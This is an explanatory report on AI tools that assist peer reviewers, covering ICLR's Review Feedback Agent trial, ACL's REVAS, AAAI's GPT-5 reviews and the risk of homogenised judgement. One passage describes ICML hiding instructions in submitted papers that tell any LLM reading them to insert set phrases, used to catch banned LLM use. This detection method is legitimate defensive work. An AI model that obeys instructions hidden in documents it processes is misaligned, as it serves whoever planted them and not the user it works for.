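# AI tools that guide peer reviewers, and whether they make scientific judgement more uniform

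## Peer reviewers and the AI help now offered to them

In peer review, researchers judge a colleague's paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Usually three or four reviewers read each paper, separately and without pay, and an editor or senior researcher uses their reports to decide whether to accept it. Many reviewers now consult large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2025, some venues have provided AI help themselves, in the form of comments on a draft review, an assistant that answers questions about the paper, or a complete AI-written review alongside the human ones.

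All of this is reviewer-side assistance, meaning AI help for the person who writes the review. The term excludes AI systems that review in a person's place and AI help for authors. As an example of help for authors, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) gave authors submitting to its 2027 conference a week with a Google tool that comments on manuscripts, and kept those comments from the reviewers. Supporters of reviewer-side assistance hope it will show reviewers, many of them beginners, what a thorough review looks like. Critics fear that reviewers who rely on the same few models will come to raise the same points and reach the same verdicts.

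### What a reviewer hands in

The main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sets out a typical review form. The reviewer first summarises the paper in terms its authors would accept. The reviewer then describes its strengths and weaknesses and rates its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The reviewer also asks a few questions, ideally ones whose answers could change the assessment, and ends with an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

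These reports go to the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviewers and recommends a decision. At NeurIPS, the area chair writes an initial meta-review before the authors reply, listing what could still change the outcome, then leads the discussion and writes a final meta-review. NeurIPS tells area chairs not to focus too much on the scores and to judge a review by its comments. Area chairs still rarely overrule unanimous reviewers, and those who want to should write a justification as thorough as a full review. So anything that makes reviewers agree more often, for good reasons or bad, is likely to affect decisions.

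Computer science conferences review full papers and are often their final place of publication. The papers arrive at one deadline, and each reviewer takes several. A journal receives manuscripts all year, and its reviewers (or "referees") typically write a free-form report. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared ICLR's structured, scored reviews with the reports of the journal Nature Communications, which have no scores. The human reviews in the sample averaged 454 words at ICLR and 550 at the journal. Many journals also keep their reports confidential, while ICLR publishes its reviews. This is one reason most of the evidence on AI assistance comes from computer science, and that evidence may not apply to a medical or economics journal.

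Guidelines agree fairly well that good criticism is specific, justified, checkable, civil and proportionate. NeurIPS regards a superficial review without evidence as worse than no review, because it may only add noise. A reviewer who doubts a paper's novelty should point to the earlier work. One who asks for another experiment should explain what question it would answer, and remember that the authors may not have the computers to run it in a few weeks. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for several computational linguistics conferences, describes similar standards in *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026). It wants comments that authors can act on and verify, and it discourages stock objections such as "this method is too simple" and treating a limitation as a weakness when the authors have acknowledged it.

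The comment "The experiments are weak" fails nearly all of these tests. "The improvement is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be chance" could be wrong, but the authors can check and answer it.

Those standards cover how to criticise a paper, not what to value in it. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined the guidelines of major AI conferences and of publishers such as Science and Elsevier, and found five recurring criteria: novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity and reproducibility. Reviewers largely decide for themselves how to weigh these criteria against one another, so two people can both write courteous, well-supported reports on the same paper and still disagree about whether it matters.

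### More papers, and more reviews with AI in them

Submissions to ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). ICLR needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a general AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Journals are also receiving more submissions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) cites a 42% rise at the management journal Organization Science after the release of ChatGPT. The journal's editors attribute the rise almost entirely to heavily AI-written manuscripts.

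ICML requires many of its authors to review so that it has enough reviewers. In the survey that Kim and colleagues ran after the 2026 conference, 37% of the respondents who gave their position were doctoral students, and the most common level of experience among reviewers was two or three previous rounds at a large machine-learning conference. The hope is that a tool might teach people like these to review.

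Many reviewers already use AI tools of their own. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, labelled 15,899 of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews (21%) as AI-generated, meaning that a model produced the text. More than half of the reviews showed some sign of AI use, and many of those were probably AI-assisted, meaning that a person wrote them with AI help. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported that a similar test labelled nearly all of the 2022 reviews as fully human-written.

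Surveys give figures of the same order, though they measure something else. The best-known survey came from the publisher Frontiers, though writers often credit it to the journal Nature, which reported it. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools, based on the survey of 1,645 researchers. The share ran from 31% in North America to 77% in China, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). In 2025, IOP Publishing found a share of 32% among physical scientists. At ICML 2026, 50.5% of the reviewers who answered Kim and colleagues had used an LLM at some point in the process. Of those users, 73.8% had polished their own text with it and 66.5% had used it to understand the paper. A reviewer who reports using AI may therefore have used it to correct one paragraph or to write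 a whole report.

### What AI-text detectors can show

Three measures of LLM use under the same ban at ICML 2026 gave very different results. The conference forbade some of its reviewers to use LLMs at all. It then hid machine-readable instructions in the papers, telling any LLM that read one to include two particular phrases in its output, and searched the reviews for those phrases. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports 795 such reviews, each checked by a person, or about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. In the anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which classed only 52.2% of those on no-LLM papers as human-written.

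Each figure has a known weakness. The hidden-phrase test almost never flags a reviewer wrongly (ICML put the chance of even one false positive across all these reviews at about 1 in 10,000), but it misses a lot of LLM use. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers whom ICML allowed to use LLMs said they had, yet the test flagged only 2.9% of such reviewers' reviews. Some of the gap arises because reviewers can polish a paragraph with an LLM without uploading the paper. The survey relies on reviewers answering honestly, and it left out those ICML had already caught. Pangram probably overcounts machine-written reviews, since detectors often give that label to a human review when an LLM has only tidied its prose. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews that found this.

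A detector is therefore useful for measuring AI use across many reviews. It labelled almost no reviews from 2022 as AI-written, so ICLR's 21% is hard to dismiss as a malfunction, although the 2022 reviews cannot show how it treats LLM-polished text. It gives much weaker evidence about an individual review, because a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 760 reviews at a conference with 76,000 human-written ones. Short texts are a further problem. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) found that Pangram classed about 300 words of his own writing as entirely AI-written and the 5,000-word essay around them as entirely human.

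Detectors cannot determine whose opinion a review contains. They may flag a reviewer who forms a view alone and asks an LLM to fix the English, yet miss one who takes the verdict from a chatbot and retypes it in plain words. The second case matters more to whether AI makes scientific judgement more uniform.

### From polishing to writing

It helps to sort the forms of assistance by how much judgement they supply.

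| Form of help | What the reviewer gets | Judgement it supplies | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing text | Their own sentences, rewritten | Very little | ICML's permissive policy |
| Explaining the paper | Summaries, background, related work | Some sense of what is central | ICML's permissive policy |
| Commenting on a draft review | Notes on vague or unsupported remarks | A view of the review, in principle not of the paper | REVAS at ACL Rolling Review |
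| Asking guided questions | Prompts about what to examine | A choice of where to look | Nearest case: the structured arm of the NeurIPS experiment |
| Showing an example review | A complete AI-written review | A full set of points, perhaps a verdict | AAAI's AI reviews, which carried no scores |
| Writing the review | Text ready to submit | Potentially all of it | ICLR, with disclosure |

The middle rows are the contested ones. REVAS reads only the review, never the submission, and ACL Rolling Review stresses that it "does not suggest content for the review". The NeurIPS experiment randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI, open-ended conversation with an LLM, or conversation with more structured guidance. A question such as "are the baselines fair?" does not give the reviewer an answer, but it does direct their attention to the baselines and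 perhaps away from the proof. An example review, meaning a complete AI-written review that human reviewers can compare with their own, goes further because it shows them how to support a criticism using criticisms of the paper they are reviewing.

Reviewers also move from one row of the table to the next. ICML's permissive policy allowed LLMs for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Yet 36.5% of the reviewers working under it told Kim and colleagues about at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming feedback (24.2%) or finding the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% had used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. Some who admitted doubtful use blamed their workload, and others were unsure what the policy allowed.

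### What venues allow

Fichtl and colleagues collected the reviewer rules of 111 venues in May 2026. Of the 63 AI and language-processing conferences, 32 allowed some uses of AI, 13 prohibited it and 17 had no policy. Only AAAI ran its own AI reviewing. The medical journals were stricter. Of the 48 surveyed, 28 prohibited AI, 18 allowed some uses and only one had no policy. The remaining journal, IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging, ran its own AI-assisted scheme.

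The contrast partly reflects two concerns, confidentiality and judgement. Of the 18 medical journals with partial rules, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript, but this does not stop a reviewer from describing the paper to a chatbot and asking what to think. The concern about judgement appears in ICML's permissive policy, which lets reviewers give the paper to an LLM that meets its privacy conditions but bars them from asking it to assess quality, suggest key points or outline the review. ICML also compared this policy with its outright ban in a randomised trial, which assigned the rule by chance. A tool like REVAS avoids both concerns because it does not receive the paper or give an opinion of it.

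Individual venues' rules vary more widely than the totals suggest. In the table of rules that Lu and colleagues checked in September 2026, Contemporary Accounting Research forbids AI even for improving the language of a finished report, while the Journal of Finance lets referees draft reports with it if they check the facts. ICLR (2025) permits LLMs and holds reviewers responsible for whatever they post. Most of these rules govern how reviewers may use AI tools, and few address how reading an AI's opinion might affect a reviewer's own.

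### Learning from a review or being led by it

The AI help may well be good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-generated reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. A new reviewer could learn a lot from reading one. For example, if it points out an error in a proof, and the reviewer checks the proof, finds the error and lowers the score, the reviewer has learned something about the paper and perhaps about how to read proofs.

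Anchoring, by contrast, occurs when a value or opinion seen beforehand pulls a judgement towards it by more than its evidence warrants. For example, a reviewer who would have given a paper 3 out of 6 reads an AI review that favours acceptance, finds no argument in it that changes their mind, and gives a 4 anyway. To an observer, this can look the same as being persuaded by an argument in the AI review, because in both cases the score moves towards the AI's recommendation.

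If many reviewers see similar machine opinions, their reviews may grow more alike, which critics call homogenisation. The word covers three things that need not occur together:

- Homogenisation of wording: three reviewers with quite different complaints all write that the paper "would benefit from a more comprehensive evaluation".
- Homogenisation of points: three reviewers, each in their own words, ask for more baselines, and nobody looks at the proof.
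- Homogenisation of verdicts: three reviewers who would have scored a paper 2, 4 and 6 on their own all give it a 4. The average has not changed, but the area chair now sees a consensus where there was a dispute.

Similarity in wording is the easiest kind to measure and probably the least harmful, but the measures don't fully separate it from similarity in the points reviewers make. Baumann and colleagues turn each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists, so two reviews score as similar when they "discuss similar aspects using similar language". Greater similarity can also come from better reviewing, as when a tool persuades every reviewer to give evidence for their objections. It becomes a problem when what reviewers notice and how they decide also grow more alike, for reasons that have little to do with the paper. An open question is whether a tool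 can teach people how to review without also supplying their opinions.

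## Feedback on the reviewer's own draft

A tool that comments on a draft review appeals to anyone worried about undue influence, because the reviewer has read the paper and formed an opinion before the AI produces anything. It might also teach people to review better, though journals spent decades trying to do that by other means with little success.

### Training reviewers before language models

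In one of the larger experiments, the British Medical Journal (BMJ) randomly assigned 607 of its reviewers to a face-to-face workshop, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three test papers over the course of the study. According to *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, the researchers had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. After the training, the two trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later, the researchers could no longer detect a benefit. The self-taught group also wrote slightly better reviews at first, but the difference was too small to matter to an editor.

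Teaching people how to review can change what they recommend, even with no AI involved. In the trained groups, 84% and 92% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. Rejection was probably the right recommendation, since the paper had nine major errors.

In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) paired new reviewers at the Annals of Emergency Medicine with mentors from the journal's top 5% of reviewers for the newcomers' first three manuscripts. Mentor and newcomer reviewed the same paper and could discuss it by email or phone. On the journal's five-point quality scale, editors gave the 24 mentored reviewers an average of 3.5 and the 22 without mentors 3.4. The trial was small, and its results are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.6.

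A simpler approach is to remind reviewers what to look for. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, arranged for medical journals to email reviewers a list of ten important details that clinical trial papers often leave out. They then checked 421 published articles. Articles reporting trial results adequately covered 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. For articles describing planned trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test is demanding because a reminder can improve the published article only if the reviewer notices that a detail is missing and asks for it, and the authors then add it.

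In a 2023 review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, Hesselberg and colleagues examined ten randomised trials of training for peer reviewers. They concluded in Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* that training may have little or no effect on the quality of peer reviews. They had little confidence in most of the evidence, because the studies were small and it was unclear whether they measured quality well. So although nobody has shown that training works, it still might.

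Comments on a draft might do better because the reviewer can still act on them. Houry and colleagues suspected that people learn complex writing skills only from prompt, detailed feedback that they can use quickly. Most journals give reviewers very little feedback, and only long after they have stopped thinking about the paper. An LLM can comment on individual sentences within minutes. Promptness alone is probably not enough, since the emails that Speich and colleagues tested also went out before most reviewers had finished. Those emails, however, gave every reviewer the same list, whatever they had written.

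Houry and colleagues wanted people to write better reviews afterwards, whereas a comment on a draft can succeed just by improving that draft. A reviewer could accept every suggestion and still write equally vague reviews the following year.

### How the Review Feedback Agent works

ICLR tried this approach on a large scale for its 2025 conference, with a system called the Review Feedback Agent. The agent checked reviews for vague or unjustified criticism, questions already answered in the submission, and unprofessional remarks. Its developers, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), describe its steps and publish its full instructions in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*. Announcing the trial in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, Zou promised that the agent would neither write nor edit reviews and that only humans would judge the papers.

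For each review that ICLR had selected for feedback, the process ran as follows:

1. The agent waited an hour after the reviewer posted the review, to leave time for fixing typos. It then took in the text of the paper and the review's summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. It did not receive the scores.
2. Two "actor" models separately compared each weakness and question with a checklist and drafted feedback on those that failed. The developers used two actors to get a wider range of suggestions.
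3. An "aggregator" merged the two lists and removed duplicates.
4. A "critic" checked that quotations from the paper were exact, corrected or deleted mistaken feedback, and cut anything too nitpicky.
5. A "formatter" paired each remaining suggestion with the comment it concerned.
6. Four automated reliability tests checked that the feedback did more than praise the reviewer, that it addressed the reviewer and not the authors, that it did not just restate the comment, and that the format was correct. If the feedback failed, the whole process ran once more. If it failed again, the reviewer received nothing.

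All five components used the same model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with different instructions. Each run took about a minute and cost about 50 cents, and the total for all the selected reviews was roughly $11,000. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and reviewers knew that an LLM had written it.

The four "reliability tests" were less strict than their name suggests, because they checked only the form of the feedback. The critic was responsible for checking whether the feedback was right about the paper. The developers also told the agent to point out a misreading only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage, so it rarely did. In practice, the agent mostly addressed vague comments, and nearly half of its suggestions asked reviewers to clarify a concern about methods.

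The instructions define a good criticism as one that locates the problem, states it plainly, explains why it matters, and gives an example of both the problem and a fix. The developers told the agent that most comments already met this standard and that it should leave those alone. Even so, it produced feedback for about 88% of the selected reviews, typically three or four suggestions each.

### From comment to revision

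Thakkar and colleagues give an example from a review of a paper on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The reviewer had objected that three of the paper's theorems depended on "interpolation", the strong assumption that, roughly, a single solution suits every device's data at once.

The agent suggested that the reviewer explain why the assumption was a problem here and how the authors might relax or justify it. It also asked whether the assumption was likely to fail in any federated learning problems.

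The new version was several times longer. The reviewer acknowledged that the authors had explained when the assumption held, and cited two earlier works. One analysed a similar algorithm without the assumption, and the other at least illustrated what happens when the assumption fails. The reviewer then asked the authors either to describe how their algorithm behaves in that case or to say what makes the proof hard to extend.

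This example shows the method working about as well as it can. The agent asked for a reason, and the reviewer supplied one from their own knowledge of the field. The objection also became milder, since the reviewer now presented the missing case as a direction for future work. Perhaps in explaining the complaint, the reviewer realised it was less serious than it had seemed.

The outcome was different in another published example, where a reviewer had complained that a paper on image classification paid little attention to other visual tasks, such as detecting objects. The agent suggested two questions for the authors, the second being "What unique challenges would arise in those domains?" The reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The developers had designed the agent to revise existing ideas and not to add new ones, and in a narrow sense it complied, because the complaint was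 the reviewer's own. But the authors then had to answer two questions that a language model had thought of, so helping a reviewer express a criticism can also mean supplying part of it.

### What the trial measured

Thakkar and colleagues tested the agent in a randomised trial. They split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would receive feedback. This selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as controls. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The agent found nothing to improve in another 2,692, and its output for the remaining 829 failed the reliability tests.

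Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's effect because it leaves out selected reviewers whose reviews were already good and who had little reason to revise. But even if none of them had revised, the rate for the whole selected group would have been 22.4%, still 13 points higher than in the control group, so the feedback clearly caused people to go back to their reviews.

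Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the agent's 69,836 suggestions, or a little under a fifth. They counted the adopted suggestions using Claude, the same model that had written the feedback, but its answers agreed with human labels on 92% of a test set of 222 suggestions.

The effect on length depends heavily on whom one compares:

| Average number of words | Control group | Selected for feedback | Revised after feedback |
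|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the review | 7 | 21 | 80 |
| In the authors' reply | 807 | 855 | 896 |
| In the reviewer's answer to that reply | 110 | 116 | 129 |

Only the first two columns compare randomly assigned groups. In that comparison, the offer of feedback lengthened reviews by 14 words on average, about 3% of a typical ICLR review. The widely quoted figure of 80 words comes from reviewers who chose to revise, and they differed from the rest in other ways. For instance, reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise, and they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

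Authors also wrote longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote slightly longer answers. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, which is plausible, since authors can say more in response to a specific objection than to a vague one. But it could also mean that authors had more demands to deal with, and word counts alone can't settle which explanation is right.

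The feedback changed acceptance decisions little, if at all. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, this result is compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about three percentage points in the acceptance rate. Average scores did not differ significantly between the groups either.

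### Were the revised reviews better?

The main evidence on quality is a blind comparison of the original and revised versions of 100 reviews, in which two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a summary of the results for ICLR's blog, Zou and Thakkar wrote that the feedback had "improved review quality in 89% of the cases".

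The 100 "cases" came only from reviewers who had revised their review, had received three or four suggestions and had adopted more than 60% of them, although a reader could easily take the word to mean all reviews that received feedback. Nearly three quarters of the reviewers who received feedback did not revise, so the sample represents those for whom the agent worked best. There is also no comparison with the 2,103 reviewers in the control group who revised without AI feedback, and whose second versions were presumably better than their first ones too.

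The raters may also have been responding partly to length. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested this at the NeurIPS 2022 conference in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They padded ten real reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding useful content, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. They asked 458 experienced reviewers and area chairs to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

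The padded versions of the reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Raters scored their coverage of the paper 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, although the padding covered nothing new. They also rated them as better supported and more constructive.

The length bias probably doesn't fully explain the 89%. Goldberg and colleagues nearly tripled the length of their reviews, whereas ICLR's revisers added 80 words on average. The published revisions also contain real improvements, such as the two citations in the federated learning example. But because of the bias, a preference for the longer version is weak evidence that its criticism is sounder. Goldberg and colleagues also found that people judging the same review disagreed about its quality 28% to 32% of the time, roughly as often as reviewers disagree about papers, so two raters are very few.

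A stronger test would use a random sample of reviews from the feedback and control groups, including unrevised ones, and have experts in each paper's subject judge whether the criticisms are correct and important. Since the agent rarely commented on misreadings, it may well have made mistaken objections clearer without correcting them. That would still help a little, because authors can rebut a clear objection more easily.

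### Did the reviews become more alike?

The 2025 paper by Thakkar and colleagues does not measure how similar the revised reviews became in wording, points or verdicts. The finding on average scores doesn't show whether verdicts became more similar, because scores can converge while their average, and even the acceptance rate, stays the same.

The trial's design would work well for testing whether feedback makes reviews more uniform. ICLR could compare the reviews of papers whose reviewers were all offered feedback with those of papers whose reviewers were offered none, and see which set is more alike. It could also compare the first drafts with the final versions.

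Without that comparison, the amount the reviews changed gives some idea of what to expect. Most reviewers ignored the feedback, and it lengthened the average review by only a few words, so large homogenisation of any kind seems unlikely. The feedback also began from each reviewer's own comments, so reviewers worried about a proof would get different suggestions from those worried about the experiments. Some convergence is most likely in wording, especially where reviewers pasted in the agent's questions. A tool whose suggestions most reviewers followed could have a much larger effect.

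### What reviewers thought of it

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the agent's comments and interviewed nine of them. They recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference, so people interested in the tool were probably more likely to take part. 57% of respondents had revised their review, about twice the rate in the trial.

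Even this group rated the tool's usefulness at an average of 4.24 on a seven-point scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. They found its comments relevant and were willing to use such a tool again, but they did not clearly regard the comments as constructive. Some who had revised their reviews still considered the feedback of little value.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to how reviewers see their job. The hard part is judging whether the work is new, sound and important, and the agent helped with writing that judgement down. Several interviewees called its comments generic. One compared them to a checklist, and another complained that advice to add detail is no use unless the tool also explains how. A third had asked for an additional experiment and explained why it was needed, and the agent then suggested asking the authors why they had not run it.

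The agent seemed shallow partly because its developers had told it not to contribute ideas. Reviewers wanted an assistant that understood the paper and engaged with its substance. Such an assistant might well be more useful, but it could also influence their opinion of the paper much more easily.

Timing involves a similar trade-off. Reviewers received the feedback after submitting, and one interviewee said he never goes back to a finished review. In that respect, even an hour's delay recreated the problem that Houry and colleagues described at journals. Earlier feedback would probably persuade more reviewers to revise, but some would then read the AI's comments while still making up their minds.

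More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their drafts (correlation −0.30). Chen and colleagues tested several background factors in a small sample, so this correlation could be due to chance. If it is real, the tool mainly affects the less experienced reviewers whom training programmes have tried to reach. They have the most to gain from the tool's advice, but are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

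The revisers mostly said they had added explanations and examples or made their wording clearer. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Chen and colleagues accept that the tool did not change decisions, but argue that it influenced what reviewers thought a good review looks like. Across thousands of reviews, this influence could gradually change what the whole field expects.

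### Whose standard the tools apply

REVAS, the tool at ACL Rolling Review, has a more explicit standard. It began in March 2026 with four general criteria: whether a comment is actionable, specific and tied to a part of the paper, verifiable, and helpful. In May its developers added checks for 10 of the 17 poor reviewing habits listed in ACL Rolling Review's guidelines. These include dismissing a result as unsurprising or a topic as too niche, and criticising a paper for language errors. Reviewers can paste the weaknesses section of their draft into the tool before submitting.

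There is little evidence so far of how well REVAS works. In the March pilot, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and it gave the drafts higher marks after reviewers edited them. The higher marks show that reviewers can meet REVAS's standard, but not that doing so improved their reviews, because the marks were based on that same standard.

Automated marks of this kind are only moderately accurate. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) used a small language model to rate how actionable review comments are and how closely they refer to the paper. Its agreement with human raters was 0.51 for actionability and 0.53 for reference to the paper, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ACL Rolling Review itself warns that flags may miss poor reviews or mark ones that are fine.

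For the May cycle, ACL Rolling Review also planned to look at how often authors complain about their reviews. This would be an independent but biased check. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their paper 1.4 points lower than those recommending acceptance, after allowing for differences in quality. A tool could therefore reduce complaints just by making reviewers more lenient.

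The standards behind REVAS and ICLR's agent come partly from the same sources. Thakkar and colleagues based their checklist on the guidelines of several AI conferences, published complaints about lazy reviewing, and ACL Rolling Review's list of poor habits. So tools built by different teams on different models can still push reviewers in the same direction, in this case toward criticism that authors can act on, which is what they tend to want.

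That goal is reasonable, but it doesn't suit every criticism. Some papers have a flaw that no revision will fix, and a reviewer helps most by telling the area chair so. One model answer in the ICLR agent's instructions concerns a reviewer who disputes a paper's central assumption and names a dataset that contradicts it. The recommended feedback is to ask the authors for evidence "rather than simply disagreeing". But the reviewer had already given a counterexample, and following the advice would have replaced it with a request for evidence.

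Both tools also check only a reviewer's criticisms. The ICLR agent was instructed to ignore comments on a paper's strengths, and REVAS receives only the weaknesses. This makes criticism more work than praise, because a reviewer has to explain why a method is "not novel" but not why it is "highly novel". The ICLR trial found no significant effect on average scores, but a venue that made such checks compulsory should monitor its scores for one.

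The two tools differ in how they handle requests for additional experiments. REVAS treats "the authors could also do extra experiment X" as a habit to question. The ICLR agent's second most common kind of feedback was a suggestion to make a request more concrete by naming particular analyses, baselines or references. A reviewer who vaguely wanted more evidence might therefore drop the request when using REVAS but turn it into a list of experiments when using the ICLR agent.

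Neither answer is obviously right, and a field that relied on a single tool would tend to adopt that tool's answer. Thakkar and colleagues published their instructions and ACL Rolling Review publishes its list, so people can see these standards and argue with them. A reviewer who privately asks a chatbot to improve a draft also gets feedback based on somebody's idea of a good review, but neither the reviewer nor the conference can look up that standard.

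## A complete AI review shown as an example

An example review gives the reviewer a full second opinion of the paper, whereas ICLR's feedback agent and REVAS are designed to leave the reviewer's opinion alone. A reviewer who has written "the experiments are weak" can see from an AI review of the same paper which experiment is weak, why that matters and what would fix it. Supporters hope that reviewers who have seen a thorough review will be reluctant to submit a short, vague one.

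Reviewers can learn from a complete AI review how to tie each criticism to a passage and propose a remedy, but they also see its criticisms of the paper they are judging. A venue that wanted to teach only the form of a review could show them a good review of another paper. Reviewers might find that less helpful, but it would contain no opinions about the paper in front of them.

### Who has proposed it

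Published proposals are similar to this idea but not identical. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human reviews at a cardiology journal and considers AI-assisted review a plausible candidate for "triage, second-opinion, and quality-floor functions". In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) recalls arguing, with two colleagues, for AI as a "quality-control and consistency tool in peer review", with humans still judging novelty and feasibility. Turner also quotes a bolder suggestion from King and Worthington, that "journals could require an AI review, generated by the journal's official AI prompt". Authors would submit this review with their paper and a letter explaining where they disagreed with it, and the editor would then call in human reviewers for hard cases.

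A "quality floor" could apply to papers or to reviewers. For papers, it would guarantee every submission at least one competent review. For reviewers, it would mean expecting each person to do at least as well as the AI. These proposals are mainly about papers, and that version is easier to defend because it requires only that AI reviews be reliably decent. The version for reviewers also requires people to review better after reading an AI review.

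### How AAAI reviewed 22,977 papers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest deployment so far, at the AAAI 2026 conference, where reviewing ran from August to November 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. Senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers would advance to a second phase. If a paper advanced, its authors could reply to the AI review, and the committee then discussed the paper in light of all its reviews. The AI reviews "were intended to provide additional input to the peer-review process", and the organisers did not present them as models to copy.

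The system used OpenAI's GPT-5, which received each paper as a PDF and as converted text, because it had misread equations and tables in early tests with the PDF alone. It examined the paper in five stages:

- **Story:** whether the problem makes sense, the claimed gap in earlier work is real and the evidence supports the main claim.
- **Presentation:** whether a researcher could easily follow the paper.
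- **Evaluations:** whether the comparisons, datasets, measures and statistics are adequate. The model could run computer code to check.
- **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables hold up, again with code available.
- **Significance:** how the paper compares with closely related work, which the model looked for on the web.

Each stage built on the results of the earlier ones. The model then compiled a draft review, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and revised it. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or missing sections, and the organisers read the ones it flagged. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered.

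AI-generated text is known to include invented references, so Biswas and colleagues checked the 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews. Every cited work existed, and the only error they confirmed was a paper credited to the wrong venue.

Although these reviews gave no score, they contained judgements that someone else might have made differently. In the significance stage, for example, AAAI instructed the model to compare each paper only with work published at leading venues and to disregard preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. A human reviewer might well count a preprint when deciding whether an idea is new. Unlike ICLR's developers, AAAI withheld the exact prompts so that authors could not write papers to exploit them.

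### What participants thought

AAAI invited authors and committee members to fill in questionnaires about individual human and AI reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), followed by suggestions for improving the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49), and thoroughness (0.48). They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

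So respondents thought the AI reviews both caught more errors and made more, as one would expect from long reviews that raise many points.

The size of these leads is hard to interpret, because different people rated the two kinds of review. Committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of those about human reviews. Authors have more reason to dislike a human review, which may have contributed to their paper's rejection. Goldberg and colleagues had already found that authors give lower ratings to reviews that recommend rejection, and AAAI's AI reviews made no recommendations. Still, authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones whether their papers were accepted or rejected. Committee members also preferred the AI reviews, but less strongly than authors did.

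Participation was voluntary, and the survey drew only 575 author responses about AI reviews, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

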